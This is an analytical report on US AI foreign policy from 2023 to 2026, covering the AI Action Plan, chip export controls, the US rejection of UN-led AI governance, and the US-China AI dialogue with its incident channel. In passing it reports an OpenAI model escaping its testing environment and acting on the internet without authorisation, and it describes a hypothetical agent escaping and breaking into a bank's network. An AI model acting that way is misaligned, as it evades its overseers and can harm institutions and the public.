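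Two items in the plan would tighten export controls. Officials would explore using location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling, work with intelligence agencies to find countries through which chips reach adversaries, and control the components of chip-making machines as well as the main systems. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS supported extending controls to components but warned that American firms would lose sales to foreign competitors if other producing countries did not join in. Trump's policy was less consistent than the plan, since he had just reversed a ban on selling one of Nvidia's AI chips to China.

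The plan then asks allies to adopt matching controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American companies may not. If they do, it recommends that the US use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the US claims control over some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. The administration preferred agreements among small groups of countries to relying only on treaty bodies. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS argued that allies already knew about the threats and that rewards, such as faster export licences, would work better. She also considered controls on foreign companies the hardest to enforce and the easiest to evade. Her colleague Geoffrey Gertz added that Trump's trade policy had made some partners doubt whether they could trust the United States at all.

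The last two items deal with safety risks, which the plan calls national security risks. CAISI would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also examine foreign models. The plan justifies this work partly by saying that dangers in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. That would have been a good reason to compare results with other governments, but the plan does not propose doing so.

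On biosecurity, the administration would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA and similar materials only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The screening is meant to stop someone from using an AI model's advice to order the parts of a dangerous pathogen. The plan calls for working with allies to get other countries to adopt the same safeguards, which is the closest the third pillar comes to Biden's kind of safety coordination.

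China offered an alternative three days later, on 26 July, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and his government published a governance plan that favoured work through the UN and help for developing countries. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing had already told the Paris summit that Beijing wanted to help set global AI rules, as Adamson and Madhani reported. A larger role for the UN would also serve China's interests by giving more influence to the developing countries it was courting. But Washington had just promised to counter Chinese influence in bodies like the UN, which made it easier for Beijing to present itself as their defender.

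### A break in policy or a change of language?

| Question | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of work abroad | A shared framework for managing AI's risks | Worldwide use of American AI, and less access to chips for adversaries |
| Preferred forum | Allies, partners and global standards bodies | An American-led alliance and small groups of allies; advocacy for US views in larger bodies |
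| Testing body's role | None named; the AI Safety Institute, announced that week, was to test models and coordinate with allied institutes | CAISI tests American models for security risks and assesses foreign ones |
| Treatment of China | Promote safety principles with "competitors" | Counter its influence and restrict its access to technology |
| What allies are asked to do | Back voluntary safety commitments, standards and guidelines | Buy American AI, match US export controls and adopt biosecurity screening |

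R Street quotes an expert at the Oxford Internet Institute who called Vance's speech "a 180-degree turnaround" from Biden. The first row supports this view, as does Janet Egan's comment on exports in the CNAS collection. She wrote that Biden had relied heavily on restricting chips and that his worldwide export rule had angered allies, whereas Trump wanted to spread American technology. Kenya and Singapore, which had faced chip caps under that rule, were now potential customers.

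Michael Depp, also writing for CNAS, saw "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down" in the item on international bodies. He pointed out that the United States had long been sceptical of enforceable UN rules on AI and had proposed vague codes of conduct, including one on military AI. Depp is right about binding rules, which Biden had not sought either. His comment does not cover joint testing or safety talks with China.

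Other evidence of continuity comes mostly from domestic policies, none of which required cooperation with another country. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found more continuity than change in the two administrations' instructions to federal agencies on buying AI. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, a Brookings fellow said that much of Biden's order resembled Trump's own first-term orders on AI. The Action Plan also funds research into how models work and how to control them, because the government wants to rely on AI in defence.

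The case that Trump broke with Biden's policy is stronger on international coordination. Biden's policy there had consisted largely of non-binding promises, so the US gave up much of it when it stopped making such promises on safety and told its testing body to resist foreign regulation. The change in policy towards China is harder to measure, because Biden had done little to carry out the plan to engage competitors that Trump dropped.

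## Opposition to global rules and talks with China, August 2025 to December 2026

In the sixteen months after the AI Action Plan, American officials repeatedly rejected global governance of AI, meaning rules or oversight set by international bodies such as the UN. They also continued some technical work with allies, and in 2026 they opened talks with China, their rival in AI. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because the US government mainly objected to bodies in which many governments could judge or constrain it, and talks with China create no such body.

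### Refusals in New York, New Delhi and Shenzhen

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to exert central control over AI. He repeated this in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit, which followed the one in Paris. The United States nevertheless joined China and more than 80 other signatories in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and imposed no obligations.

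That month the United States voted against appointing the 40 experts on the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the appointments with 117 states in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits and has no power to make or recommend rules, so opposition to binding rules cannot explain the US vote. The administration evidently did not want the UN to become an authority on AI at all.

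At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in" (quoted in Prescott, 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment). He also compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes.

He was milder about the risks on 19 November, when he spoke in Shenzhen to the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. He called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which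 relies on White House press pool reports, has "any form of robust regulation", which would cover American laws as well as international ones. "Globalist" is probably the correct word, because Trump had used it at the UN two months earlier and it also appears in Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

Xi told the same meeting that AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth", and he offered $20 million to support APEC cooperation. Castillo and Kurtenbach report that he and other Asian leaders wanted the technology to be fairly shared and regulated. China had held much the same position at the UN since 2024.

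### What continued with allies

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Addresses the UN General Assembly* (2025) found little in Trump's September 2025 speech about how countries might cooperate. Trump did make one proposal for using AI in arms control, saying his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and equipment for making vaccines can often make weapons too. AI might help by searching trade records, publications or satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, but it would not give inspectors access to closed laboratories. Trump also did not explain why a suspected state would trust an American system.

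Cooperation on testing models continued more quietly. In autumn 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea, all of which provided for CAISI to work with the partner's AI institute. The network of safety institutes also survived. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as CAISI had, and Britain took over as coordinator. American officials were still willing to compare measurements with governments they trusted, but they no longer led the network, which the United States had chaired in San Francisco.

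### From Beijing to the White House

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed there to open a dialogue on AI. They did so even though Kratsios had recently written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The two leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

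Officials held the first session four months later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that it took place in the United States, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Diplomats had already met in Geneva in 2024, but this was the first session under that arrangement. The ministry said the round also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, and gave no details of what the negotiators had said about AI.

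The choice of forum also put finance and trade officials in charge. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used these meetings to work on a direct line for AI emergencies. Finance and trade officials have the authority to make deals, which the technical experts sent to Geneva lacked, but they know less about how an AI model might fail and can more easily treat safety as one more item to bargain over.

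Xi then came to Washington for a state visit that ended on 25 September. The White House published its account of the agreements late that night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are the same in substance. Each includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in the autumn and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

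The most visible difference is the name, which is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the White House and the "AI Dialogue" for Beijing. Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI, but the word normally means a system far more capable than any human, so an American reader might assume that the talks cover only such systems. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI", as did Xi in Shenzhen. The dates differ slightly too, with the Americans promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

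### An undefined incident channel

Neither government said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The form of the channel is uncertain too. Prescott suggests that it may amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier phoning each other in a crisis, and cites a report in *WIRED* that a more formal version lacked Trump's approval and explicit Chinese consent. China does agree to set up a channel in the State Council's text, but the text does not show that Beijing has accepted any particular design.

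These gaps would matter in an emergency. If a Chinese company's AI agent got onto the internet during testing and broke into an American bank's network, officials in Washington would see an attack coming from Chinese computers and have to decide whether the Chinese state was behind it. A prompt call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating, but only if the company had noticed the escape and told its government, and an official was willing to admit it to a rival. The Americans would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered the attack could offer the same one. A useful agreement would need to specify when companies must report, how quickly governments must pass the reports on, and what technical evidence should come with them.

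A real case arose the week of the summit. Prescott, citing *Fortune*, writes that an OpenAI model had escaped its secure testing environment the previous weekend and acted on the internet without authorisation. Other OpenAI agents had interacted with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, in unexpected or worrying ways. The published agreement does not specify whether Washington should have called Beijing if any of those websites had been Chinese.

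### The exchange due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices at the Shenzhen meeting for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

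Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. It does not mention a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, as governments often do with technical talks, but there is no public confirmation that the November exchange took place and no published result from it.

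### Chip sales as a test of the race

The administration's language about a race for dominance implied keeping the best American chips away from China, but it did so only some of the time. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed to satisfy Biden's limits, to Chinese customers without a licence. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from such sales. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip that Biden's rules had kept from China, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

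Officials defended the sales by arguing that Chinese companies would otherwise turn to Chinese chips and stop depending on American ones. This argument fits the Action Plan's aim of spreading American technology, though the plan had excluded adversaries, but it fits poorly with the view that computing power decides who wins the AI race.

The United States also delayed an export control in return for trade concessions. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* describes a deal that postponed a new rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until 10 November 2026. The rule was meant to stop those firms from buying through subsidiaries. The administration never made the "chips for safety" deal that Singer had warned against.

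The practical effect on chips was smaller than the announcements suggested. Stan reports that the licensed chips were still not being shipped in September 2026. American policy was one obstacle, but Beijing had also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and wanted them to use domestic suppliers.

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in a data centre abroad. Experts told Castillo and Kurtenbach that the change closed a large loophole that had given access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The reporting rule for cloud companies that Biden's officials never finished would have been less restrictive.

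Trump's chip policy therefore both loosened and tightened controls, and neither the AI race nor the talks fully explain it. Washington issued the new curbs days before Trump met Xi, which shows that it was not holding back on controls to protect the AI dialogue. China still went ahead with the meeting, as it had with the Lima statement while Biden's controls were in place.

### Why the talks happened in 2026

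In May Singer attributed the opening to new models' abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. Each country would then be exposed to criminals using the other's models, whichever was ahead. This account fits the timing and helps explain why a Treasury secretary took such an interest.

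He also thought China had changed. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. If so, the two sides shared a technical subject, which they had lacked in Geneva.

AI incidents do less to explain the talks as a whole, because the leaders agreed to the talks in May and the OpenAI escape that Prescott describes happened in September. Alarm about AI may still have shaped the incident channel. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that month that they were slowing development. OpenAI also called for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. But Bessent was already working on the incident channel with Chinese officials during the weekend of the escape,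 before OpenAI disclosed the escape.

Trade diplomacy best explains the setting for the AI talks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Both leaders needed results from a series of scheduled summits, and an AI dialogue was an easy way to show progress. But trade does not explain why they chose testing and incidents as subjects, which Singer's account explains more convincingly. The most plausible reading is that officials used the meetings made possible by the trade truce to discuss new AI capabilities.

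The United States and China began talking about AI before any AI catastrophe, prompted at most by warnings, alarming test results and escapes that did limited harm. Similarly, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 after a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis. The common claim in AI safety that governments will coordinate only after a disaster is therefore wrong about talks and telephone lines. It may still hold for limits on what companies can build, because neither government has offered any. After meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Prescott.

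### Sceptics and optimists

Prescott considered the Washington summit a missed chance at the worst possible time. Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies together with Xi and gave them a state dinner while those companies were disclosing that they could not fully control their models. Anthropic reported misaligned behaviour from its newest model at least 1.5 per cent of the time. Prescott wanted guardrails, even if each country adopted its own in parallel, and warned that the summit would look like a "fatal blunder" if a more harmful incident happened before they were in place. He also doubted that the administration would act consistently at home, because it had restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model that summer and soon lifted the restrictions.

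Chinese scholars were more positive, though more about the process than the results. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Both have reason to speak well of a process that Xi had personally endorsed. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University took a position between theirs and Prescott's. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

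Writing before either summit, Singer argued for limited talks in which the two governments would compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not share their methods for extracting sensitive data from models, or any specialist knowledge, such as in biology, that could itself increase the danger. American companies would advise on what could be shared. He ruled out a grand bargain to end the competition.

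Bessent's plans for November closely resembled this proposal, which is the best evidence that the dialogue could become useful. But Prescott is right about what the two governments had delivered by the end of September, and they have disclosed nothing further since. Exchanging test methods would not require a treaty, looser chip controls or any retreat from Trump's stance at the UN, so opposition to global rules would not justify failing to do even that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
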